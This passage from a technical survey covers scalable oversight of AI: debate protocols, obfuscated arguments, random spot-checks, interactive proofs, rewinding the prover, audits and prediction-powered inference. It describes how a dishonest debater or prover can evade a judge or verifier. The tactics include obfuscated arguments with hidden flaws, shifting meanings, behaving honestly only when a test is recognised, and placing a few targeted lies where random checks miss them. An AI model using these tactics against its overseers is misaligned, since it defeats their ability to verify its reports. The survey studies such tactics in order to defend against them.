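Free-form debates did not reach this standard, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a difficult question or pretend not to understand it. Barnes and colleagues therefore made both sides present short lists of claims, and each round went deeper into one disputed claim.

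The dishonest debater then took advantage of ambiguity, for example by using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice with its air bubble in another. The answer to this was cross-examination. A debater can put a question to a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which does not know what has happened since and so cannot choose whichever meaning is now convenient. (With human debaters, the team had to approximate this, for instance by going back and replaying part of the debate.)

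The remaining problem was obfuscated arguments. In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise it would be possible to build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

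Barnes and Christiano worked out a general method for constructing arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's false answer were correct, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for the subclaim and argues that it implies the answer. One of these two arguments is flawed, but it is hard to know which. The debater then repeats the procedure for each argument.

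Alice can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that nobody can settle and claiming both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. To defend "A", she picks another unsettled statement B and claims "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these two is false, and which one depends on B. She can defend "A implies F" in the same way with a third statement. After ten levels she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

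They drew trees of claims for three of the physics questions, with the main claim at the top and its supporting claims below. In the dishonest trees, the only way to find the flaw seemed to be to look at every claim. They also drew parts of two honest trees. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in.

At the ends of the branches, where the judge has to decide, the two sides often gave almost the same probability. The largest gap was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is a lot to expect from someone new to the subject. But that much certainty is necessary when an argument depends on every step being right. If it has 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument is only 29% likely to be right. If each step is 99% likely, the figure is 74%.

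An honest argument and an obfuscated one therefore look much the same to the judge. Both involve a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely, and another who insists that there is one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. The judge also can't identify the dishonest argument by the fact that it doesn't reflect how the debater actually thinks about the problem, because honest experts often reach their conclusions through intuition and then have to construct a longer argument for the layperson. An expert may feel that an argument approaches the problem in an odd way, but that feeling is also a heuristic that the judge cannot check.

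The experimental evidence is limited. Barnes said on AXRP that her team had not robustly shown that obfuscated arguments work as a tactic. They had written a number of these arguments, reviewed them, and judged that a person could get good at producing them, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The theoretical examples are solid, so obfuscated arguments certainly exist, but we don't yet know how often an AI could construct one on an ordinary question.

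In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader suspected that obfuscated arguments might often be hard to construct, because the lie has to be spread thinly over many claims that don't contradict each other. Someone replied that weak versions of these arguments are common. Whenever the task is to find the best option, a debater can defend a mediocre answer that more work would improve on. But an opponent with more time can usually win such a debate. Factoring is unusual because even a great deal of extra work reveals nothing until the factor turns up.

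### Arguments that are small or robust

Because of obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano would trust only arguments that are small or robust. A judge can rely on debaters with limited computing power to find a flaw only if random checking would find it too.

Barnes and Christiano also put this in terms of complexity classes. If debaters have unlimited computing power, the original protocol can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. If debaters have to finish in reasonable time, the guarantee covers only MA, the class of problems for which someone can write down a complete proof of manageable length and a checker that uses some randomness can verify it. Debate would still save human effort on these problems, but it could no longer settle questions whose full arguments are too large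 for anyone to write.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a precise version of this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice concludes that it is justified because 66 do. If her conclusion is false, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which claims are false. If he checks one at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a false one. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one false claim is enough to make her conclusion wrong, and Bob's chance can be as low as one in 50.

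The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition is ρ. For 66 papers out of 99, the best choice is a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. If Bob picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weight, he therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

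The debate continues on the chosen subclaim. After d levels, Bob catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so it takes on the order of ρᵈ debates to catch it reliably. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is about 64 debates, whereas the full tree with 99 branches at each level would have almost a million endpoints. Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that ρ is above an agreed limit. The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that works with probabilities. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a related condition for a single prover, which is that the result survives errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers.

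In the software review, all 1,000 judgements have to hold, so ρ is 1,000. Catching a single error would take on the order of 1,000 debates, so the overseer might as well check everything. If an honest Alice's only argument has this form, she loses under any low limit on ρ, even though she is right. She also has to be able to answer every subquestion correctly, down to claims a human can judge. This excludes an honest AI that has reliable intuition but can't explain what that intuition is based on.

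Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box and each endpoint of the tree is a separate question. This assumption is harsh, because human judgements follow patterns, so an answer about one study is evidence about similar studies. A better protocol would have to use such patterns or exploit limits on what Alice can compute.

### Questions with a planted answer

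Brown-Cohen and Irving had already tried to exploit Alice's limits. In an obfuscated argument, Alice pretends to know things that she does not, so Bob should be able to expose her with a test. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether various ranges contain a factor of the product. Bob knows the answers because he chose the primes. If the copy gets them wrong, Bob has shown that Alice cannot answer such questions, and he can win the debate on his own question. Otherwise, he has to go back and attack a step in the original argument.

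Bob's number is a trapdoor question, which is hard for everybody except the person who made it. The repair works only if Bob can produce such questions and Alice cannot tell them apart from the ones that come up in the debate. Otherwise, she can behave honestly only when she recognises a test.

Producing questions with planted answers is sometimes infeasible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output or work backwards from it. Suppose the question is whether, for a given x, there is a w such that hashing x and w together gives all zeros. To plant an answer, Bob would need an x and a w that hash to all zeros, and finding even one such pair is infeasible. Planting an answer becomes easy if the question is instead whether some w makes the hash equal to a given y, because Bob can choose y to fit his answer. He picks x and w at random, computes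 their hash, and uses the result as y.

Brown-Cohen and Irving looked for a general condition that would always give Bob this freedom. One candidate was that each type of question should come up about as often as its opposite. Bob could then take any proposed answer and ask whichever version it satisfies. But a question can be easy when its opposite is intractable. Finding a route through a network that is shorter than some limit is easy, but there is no known efficient method that works in general for finding one that is longer than the limit and visits no point twice. The condition would therefore require an honest Alice to answer intractable questions.

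A reader raised a simpler objection, that the fresh copy of Alice could just say "I don't know". The reply conceded that this counts against Alice only if Bob's question is about as hard as those in her argument, and that nobody knew how to define that similarity usefully. In the software review, for example, Bob could plant a hidden route to the delete function in some similar code and ask whether there is one, but this would be a fair test only if planted routes look like the ones programmers create by accident.

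### Whether decomposition can reproduce an intuition

These protocols depend on whether a large enough tree of small steps can capture what an expert knows. The standard thought experiment is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. HCH is the ideal that amplification is meant to approximate.

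Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, doubted that such a tree could know everything that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan knew. Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 results, often without proofs, and described some of his ideas as sudden insights. Later mathematicians proved most of the results step by step, so explicit reasoning can verify them. Zhu saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuition that led Ramanujan to them.

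One reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argued that the stories exaggerate how mysterious Ramanujan's intuition was. In one story, he is asked to find a house x on a street numbered from 1 to n such that the house numbers to its left have the same sum as those to its right. He immediately gives a continued fraction that produces every solution. But the condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, a form of Pell's equation, which is usually solved with continued fractions. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believed that Ramanujan had worked out every step.

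This makes Ramanujan a weaker example, but it does not answer Zhu's point about AI. Experienced mathematicians can retrace Ramanujan's steps because they share most of his concepts, whereas an AI's heuristics may not resemble human thought in this way. Wei Dai replied that HCH would presumably have to reverse-engineer an AI theorem prover to understand why its methods work, and that the computation this requires could grow faster than any polynomial in the computation needed to run the prover. That would also undermine the two-oracle model's more optimistic assumption that translating a heuristic into human steps takes a manageable amount of work.

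An overseer may not need to reproduce an intuition to use it. Someone who had checked a few hundred of Ramanujan's claims and found nearly all true would have good reason to take the next one seriously. Barnes and Christiano similarly suggest that if nobody can find a class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot the flaws, overseers would have to trust the heuristics a model has learned from its training data, without verifying each use through debate. They were exploring an approach called "learning the prior" to justify that trust.

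Debate is poorly suited to establishing such a track record. As Barnes explained on AXRP, an AI could in principle report how well its heuristic performed on each half of the training data, and its opponent could challenge whichever figure was wrong. But a reasonably efficient model does not record how each of its rules performed on each example, so neither debater would know which half to challenge, the same position Bob was in with RSA-2048.

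## Spot-checking whether a heuristic was applied as claimed

An overseer can check answers at random even if nobody knows which ones are false. Suppose an AI draws a conclusion from a million answers that it attributes to a heuristic, such as a classifier that flags suspicious bank transfers. The overseer runs the classifier on a random sample of those transfers and compares the results with what the AI reported. This tests whether the AI reported the classifier's answers faithfully, not whether the classifier is good at spotting fraud, so a "false" answer here is one that the classifier did not give.

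### How many checks are enough

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, one random check misses them with probability below 1 − ε, and k checks all miss with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. Getting this below 5% takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) checks, or roughly 3/ε. For ε = 1%, 299 checks are enough, whether there are ten thousand answers or a billion.

Random checks usually miss rare false answers. If exactly one of the million answers is false, 299 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding it, and raising that chance to 95% would take 950,000 checks. In the software review with 1,000 judgements, 299 checks would find a single misreported judgement about 30% of the time. Random checking is therefore useful mainly for conclusions that a few false answers cannot overturn.

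The formula also assumes that the AI settles on its answers before it learns which ones the overseer will check. An overseer could ensure this by collecting all million answers first, but would still have to check whether the conclusion follows from them, which may take more computing power than the overseer has. Two protocols from 2026 deal with both problems without requiring the overseer to read the full list.

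### Why classical interactive proofs do not help directly

Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known how a weak verifier can check an enormous computation by questioning a single untrusted prover. The method rewrites the computation as polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, so "x or y" is −7 when x = 3 and y = 5.

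Those extra values make cheating detectable because the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime, where two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. A single false step, which random checks of the original computation would miss, therefore becomes an error at nearly every point. If the prover misstates a polynomial, the verifier will almost certainly notice by checking one point chosen at random.

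A black box can't be rewritten this way. For example, an engineer can judge whether an input can reach a certain function, but the polynomial method would need the engineer's answer for an "input" in which numbers like 3 and 5 replace some of the zeros and ones, and no such input exists.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute concludes that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. *How to Avoid Debate* starts from this claim. In oversight the verifier is a person, and nobody can write a person's judgement as a circuit, let alone a polynomial.

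The team offers this as a rule of thumb. They have not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and they would welcome an exception, because techniques that do not relativise are often more powerful. Other methods become available if a program can verify in place of a person. Satisfying the rule is also necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits but leaves out the AI's own intuition, so Brown-Cohen and Irving added a second oracle to their model.

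With a single prover, no general solution can relativise. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) study computations that consult a random oracle, which gives a random but fixed answer to every question. They prove that for some computations of t steps, the verifier must ask the oracle a number of questions that grows in proportion to t. This remains true if the prover and verifier exchange more messages, or if the prover is assumed to have limited computing power.

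Suppose, for example, that the oracle gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and the prover claims that the number of yeses is even when it is odd. The prover picks one answer at random, reverses it in its own records, and then acts as an honest prover would if the oracle had given that answer. A verifier who puts 100 questions to the oracle has at most a 10% chance of checking the reversed answer. If the verifier misses it, everything they see is consistent with an honest proof, so a verifier who accepts honest proofs will accept this one too.

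### Conclusions that survive some false answers

The example works only because any single answer can reverse the conclusion. *How to Avoid Debate* excludes such cases by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For instance, a majority vote over 1,000 answers, 700 of them yes, is ε-robust for ε = 19.9%, because changing any 199 answers still leaves at least 501 yes.

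If the computation is ε-robust and the prover's conclusion is wrong, any list of answers that leads to this conclusion must contain more than a fraction ε of false ones. Random checks are good at finding errors that common. The simplest version of the protocol has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list.
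2. The prover proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the claimed conclusion follows from the list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

The second step does not involve the oracle, because the answers are already in the list, so it is an ordinary computation that classical methods can verify. The verifier consults the oracle only in the last step. For ε = 1%, it asks 200 questions and misses every false answer about 13% of the time. Running the protocol twice reduces that chance to below 2%.

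The prover computes the fingerprint with a hash tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short value is left. To reveal one entry out of a million, it also supplies about 20 hashes that connect the entry to this final value. To replace the entry afterwards, the prover would need to find two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to do that for a good hash function. The protection therefore holds only against provers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* also has a version that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more communication and more work from the verifier.

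The prover has to commit to a list of answers because later questions may depend on earlier ones. For example, the reviewing AI might first judge which of two functions, A or B, handles an uploaded file, and then judge whether that function checks the file's size. Suppose the heuristic answers A to the first question, but only B checks sizes. Without a committed list, the prover can report "A" if the verifier looks at the first answer and "B checks the size" if the verifier looks at the second. Each report is faithful to the heuristic, but no honest run contains both. Once the list is fixed, the prover can't use these two answers to show that the file's size is checked, because the second question has to be about the function named in the first answer.

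The version without hashing has a subtler form of the same problem. The prover shows that the later questions follow from some list of earlier answers close to the correct one, but many lists are that close, and the prover could choose among them after seeing what the verifier asks. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum for each round of questions, designed so that no two lists close to the correct one can share it. The number of checks then grows with the number of rounds as well as with 1/ε.

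*How to Avoid Debate* also gives a protocol that needs no robustness if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover encodes its questions in a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question and G(2) the second, and encodes the answers in a second polynomial, F, in the same way. It commits to both and proves that the conclusion follows. The verifier picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries the oracle to check whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If even one answer is false, F differs from the polynomial that the true answers would produce, and the two agree at very few points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance that they agree at u is at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

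This protocol catches one false answer in a million with a single question, but the question G(u) is almost never one that anybody would ask. That is manageable for a database, because there is a standard way to extend a table of entries to a polynomial, but not for a human expert. A neural network accepts any numbers as input, but nothing guarantees that its outputs follow a low-degree polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* presents the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, and the problem remains open for that broader class.

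### Rewinding the prover

An overseer usually controls the computer the AI runs on. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this control in place of the hash tree. The verifier saves a snapshot of the prover and later restores it, so the prover has no memory of what happened in between. Cross-examination in the physics debates worked similarly.

The prover first runs the computation, then uses an error-correcting code to encode the oracle's answers and a record of every step. The encodings of two different records differ in a large share of positions, so the verifier can detect a mistake in the computation by reading only a few. The verifier saves a snapshot of the prover once the encoding is done, and for each position it wants to read, it restores the snapshot and asks for that position alone, so the prover never sends the whole encoding. Since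 the prover never learns what else the verifier has asked, it has no better chance of fooling the verifier than if it had written out the whole encoding beforehand.

The code does not help in the same way with the oracle's answers, because a list that contains a false answer also has a valid encoding. The verifier still has to decode some randomly chosen answers and compare them with the oracle, and the computation still has to be ε-robust. *How to Avoid Debate* requires robustness on every input, whereas Guan and colleagues need it only on the input in question.

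Rewinding protects the verifier even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite October's AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a preprint from October 28, 2026, which assumes those results are correct and derives a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, the basis of many encryption systems. None of these results is an attack on hash functions. Avoiding cryptography also saves time. On a task with no oracle, the rewinding prover ran about twice as fast as the prover in Flock, one of the fastest cryptographic systems.

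Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that identifies the digit from just six nonzero pixels of an image and is correct for 59.4% of random choices of pixels. The computation ran the classifier on between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) such views of one image and reported whether more than half of its predictions were a given digit. At every size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 classifier queries, typically 76, to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion, whereas direct evaluation would have taken up to 2²⁶ queries.

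These numbers follow from the sampling rule. For the typical image, reversing the majority would have required changing about 31% of the guesses. With ε = 0.31, k = 77 is the smallest count for which (1 − ε)ᵏ falls below 2⁻⁴¹, the target that Guan and colleagues set for this part of the protocol. The count barely changes with the size of the computation because ε barely changes.

The protocol did less well on computing time. For the largest computation, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation, and the verifier was slower than direct evaluation for anything under about seven million views. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because the experiment looked up the classifier's guesses in a table. If each guess took a second of computing or an hour of an expert's time, the number of questions would matter far more than this extra computing time.

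Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows little about real oversight. They picked images for which the majority vote on the first 256 views was correct and reasonably robust. A majority vote also doesn't need a prover, since the verifier could estimate the result by itself from a sample of about 76 views. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, but the experiment included neither.

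The guarantee also fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind. An AI agent that can write files, send messages or use the internet would have many such places, so the verifier would have to cut off this access or restore everything the agent had changed. The protocol also does not count the work of saving and restoring, although each restore of a real model means copying its state.

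### Doing without robustness

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) removes the need for robustness by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The prover collects a signed answer to every question, then proves that all the signatures are valid and that the conclusion follows. Even one false answer among a million would now be detectable, because it would have no valid signature.

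Chiesa and colleagues developed the protocol for cases where the evidence is confidential, such as an employee's medical records, and the verifier should learn only whether the conclusion is correct. They prove that without changing the oracle, no protocol can offer this privacy for every oracle computation, even if it adds an opponent.

The overseer has to trust that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the key secret. Signing could work well for a heuristic that is a separate program, since trusted hardware could run it and sign its outputs. But signing does not save any human effort. If the oracle is an engineer's judgement, the engineer has to make and sign all million judgements.

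An honest opponent can also substitute for robustness, and it requires very little work from the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a computation has about a million simple logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge needs 20 bits to read which operation Bob means, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and three more to read Alice's result for that operation and the values of its two inputs. The judge can then see whether Bob is right. In general, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough for a computation with s operations.

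The judge cannot do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places it might look, so if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random and be wrong a third of the time saves at most three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

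Random checks would need 950,000 answers to have a good chance of finding one false step in a million, while this judge needs 23 bits, only because Bob knows where to look. The theorems assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Bob does not know where to look when he faces an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes for debaters with limited resources, for debates that involve human judgement, and for judges such as language models whose inner workings the debaters cannot see. The count also measures human effort imperfectly, because it treats a bit copied from the transcript the same as one that takes an engineer half an hour to decide.

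### Whose answers the verifier is checking

The single-prover protocols all assume that the verifier can query the same oracle as the prover, and that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. AlphaFold comes close to meeting these assumptions because it is a separate program with fixed weights. If an AI reports AlphaFold's prediction for a protein, the overseer can run AlphaFold on the same protein with the same settings and compare the results.

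A reviewing AI's sense that code looks safe is part of the AI, so the overseer cannot run it separately. The overseer can ask a fresh copy of the AI whether the input can reach the delete function. But if training rewarded approvals, the copy may write "cannot reach" for the same reason as the original. Their agreement shows that the AI is consistent, but not that either answer reflects what it has learned about code.

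If the oracle is human judgement, the prover has to predict what a person would say, because it cannot ask a person a million questions. Suppose an honest AI predicts correctly 99% of the time. The probability that 299 checks all match is then only about 5%, so a verifier that requires every check to match will almost always reject an honest report. The verifier can tolerate some mismatches if the conclusion is robust enough. For example, if more than 10% of the answers would have to be false to reverse the conclusion, the verifier can check 100 answers and accept up to four mismatches. The honest AI then fails about 0.3% of the time, and an AI with a wrong conclusion passes at most about 2.4% of the time.

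Even a perfect match does not show whether the oracle is right. In the MNIST experiment, the checks establish what most of the classifier's guesses were. If somebody writes a 7 that the classifier labels as a 1 in nearly every view, the vote for 1 is very robust and every check passes. Measuring how often this happens requires ground truth.

### Checking robustness itself

All protocols based on random checks take ε as given, so a verifier who overestimates it will make too few checks. For a simple vote, anyone who knows the true answers can work out ε by counting, as Guan and colleagues did for every MNIST image they used. A real verifier doesn't know the true answers, so only the prover can tell whether the vote was 700 to 300, which is robust, or 501 to 499, which is not.

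For votes and other counts, the verifier can avoid assuming anything about robustness by demanding a margin. Suppose the AI claims that more than half of 1,000 answers are yes, and the verifier requires it to list at least 600 yeses. If the claim is false, there are at most 500 true yeses, so at least 100 of the listed answers are false, and 29 random checks will find one with at least 95% probability. But an honest AI with only 550 true yeses cannot get its claim accepted, even though the claim is true.

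More complicated computations have no such shortcut. A computation with 1,000 answers is robust to ten changes only if no set of ten or fewer changes reverses the result, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of exactly ten. Checking this for arbitrary computations is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always works. An opponent can prove that a computation is not robust by finding a small set of changes that reverses the result, but if the opponent finds none, one may still exist.

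Changing answers at random and seeing whether the conclusion changes is a weak test. If a conclusion is reversed only when two particular answers out of 1,000 are both wrong, ten random changes include both about once in 11,000 attempts, so a thousand such tests would most likely never reverse it. A dishonest prover who knows which two answers matter needs only two lies, and checking 299 answers at random misses both about half the time.

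An overseer could instead try to make the computation robust to errors. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing each question, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. It leaves open how to turn this into a theory and which realistic oversight tasks would qualify. Such redundancy is a sensible protection against occasional mistakes, but it can backfire against a prover who chooses where to lie.

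In the software review, suppose the heuristic judges 999 points to be safe and one to be unsafe. The prover can hide the problem with one false answer out of 1,000, or 0.1%. If the review includes every question in five different wordings, the prover needs three false answers out of 5,000, or 0.06%. The overseer would then need about 3,160 random checks, up from 950, to have a 95% chance of finding a false answer. Repeating only the questions that could alone overturn the conclusion would be more efficient, but an overseer who knows there are just a few of these can check them all.

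## Measuring how often a heuristic is wrong

Even when an AI reports a heuristic's answers faithfully, the overseer has to find out how often those answers are wrong. The overseer can measure this directly with an audit, in which people work out the correct answers for a random sample of cases and compare them with the heuristic's answers. If an audit is too expensive or impossible, the overseer can look for contradictions among the heuristic's own answers. Contradictions are much less useful for deciding whether to trust a heuristic, because they can only show that its error rate is above some level, while an audit can show that it is below one.

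### Auditing against correct answers

The sampling rule for spot checks also applies to audits. If auditors find no errors in n random cases, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the heuristic's error rate is at most about 3/n. They therefore need about 3,000 cases to show that the rate is at most one in 1,000, and about three million to show that it is at most one in a million. If they find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 million cases to show a rate of at most one in a million.

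However, each check now requires the correct answer, not just a second run of the heuristic. In the software review, one engineer spending half an hour on each judgement would need nine months to audit 3,000 judgements and about 750 years to audit three million.

The reference labels can also be wrong. Suppose the labels in an audit are wrong 2% of the time, and the heuristic agrees with all 3,000 of them. The heuristic then disagrees with such labels in at most 0.1% of cases, but it is also wrong wherever it agrees with a wrong label, so its true error rate could be as high as 2.1%. However many cases an audit includes, it cannot show that a heuristic's error rate is lower than that of the labels. A perfect heuristic would also look worse than one that repeats the labelers' mistakes, because it would disagree with 2% of the labels.

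Wrong labels are especially common among difficult cases. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that AI models tend to classify wrongly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that a person relabeled a sample of these images and found that about 41% of the original labels were wrong. Selecting images that models fail on also selects mislabeled images, because a correct answer is counted as an error when the label is wrong. Two AI judges working together missed about a third of the wrong labels that the person found.

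For some judgements, people disagree about the correct label. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people graded AI agents' work on three criteria. On one criterion, they gave the same label only 65% of the time before discussing their differences. Leaving out the disputed labels changed the ranking of the automated evaluators on that criterion, so the paper does not rank them on it.

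Some benchmarks use AI labels where human labels are missing. The suite in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) has 54 directories of code, but human experts scored only 15. A model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39, so a judge that does well on the suite has mostly shown that it agrees with another model. This would matter less if labeling errors were random. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses about 100 trusted labels to estimate the extent to which AI judges make the same mistakes. Random errors in those labels hardly affect the estimate, but a systematic bias could distort it.

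An audit also covers only the kinds of cases it sampled. Suppose all 3,000 audited judgements concerned popular web frameworks, and the heuristic got every one right. If one in 20 changes in actual use involves a rare framework, and the heuristic is wrong about half of those, its overall error rate is about 2.5%, or 25 times the 0.1% limit the audit seemed to establish. An overseer who knows about the rare framework can audit it separately, but reaching the same limit there takes another 3,000 cases, and nobody can sample a framework that does not exist yet. An attacker who has found one type of file that the heuristic misjudges can also choose to upload only that type, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how often the attack will succeed.

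### Combining a few true labels with many model labels

Statisticians can use cheap AI labels without trusting them by measuring the labels' error on a sample that experts also check. Suppose a company wants to know how often a coding model's answers are right. An AI judge accepts 92% of 100,000 answers. Experts then check another 400 answers and find that 88% are right, while the judge accepts 93% of the same 400. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about five percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 92 − 5 = 87%.

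This method, called prediction-powered inference, adds the judge's average on the large set to the average difference between the truth and the judge's verdict on the small set. The correction removes the judge's bias, however large, provided both sets are random samples of the same kind of cases. The method also reduces uncertainty when the judge is usually right, because the experts' labels are needed only to measure the judge's mistakes. In the example, if the judge's only mistake is to accept an extra 5% of answers, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. With the experts' 400 labels alone, it would be 1.6 points, and the experts would have to label about 880 answers to reduce it to 1.1.

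Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many true labels such methods can save. If c is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, an unbiased method that samples cases at random can make n true labels at most as informative as n/(1 − c²) true labels used alone. They also proved that c² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, so using such a judge is at best equivalent to doubling the number of true labels.

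For example, suppose a model's answers and a judge's verdicts on them are each right 99% of the time. Even if the judge rejects every one of the model's mistakes, it can still wrongly reject an equal number of correct answers, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The formula then gives a factor of 1.98. A judge that accepts everything would also be right 99% of the time, but it would save no labels. High agreement with human experts is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful.

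In practice the savings were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA2-7B. Letting judges give probabilities raised the factor a little, to just over two for a model about 5% less accurate than its judge.

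Without correction, a judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

The limit matters for oversight because the hardest models to evaluate are those that may be better than any available judge. Even if a judge halves the number of labels needed, certifying an error rate of one in a million still takes about 1.5 million labels. The saving can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 20. But heuristic steps are difficult for oversight because there is often no easier way to check them.

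Several papers refine these methods. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares prediction-powered inference with an older correction that uses the judge's error rates to calculate how many answers are right. For example, if a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones, and 65% of all answers, then 60% of the answers must be right, since 0.95 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 65%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the estimate itself and allows them to differ between groups of cases.

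This correction can go badly wrong if the error rates were measured on different cases from the ones being corrected. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used two AI judges to estimate the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard. The estimate ranged from 42% to 87% depending on which image set was used to measure the judges' error rates. It was 48% when the error rates were measured against the human labels.

Correcting a known bias can also make a judge worse. AI judges often prefer longer answers, and one obvious fix is to adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on machine-written summaries that people had scored, where the task was to identify the best ones. The success rate fell from 0.52 to 0.43 because people also preferred the longer summaries. Human scores were needed to tell whether length was a bias or a sign of quality.

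Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to use the labels collected so far to choose which cases people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) does this for comparisons between pairs of models and still gives valid error bars. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved does not cover such methods. However, when they divided the cases into groups and sampled each group separately, an AI judge still rarely more than halved the number of labels needed.

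### Checking a program against its own answers

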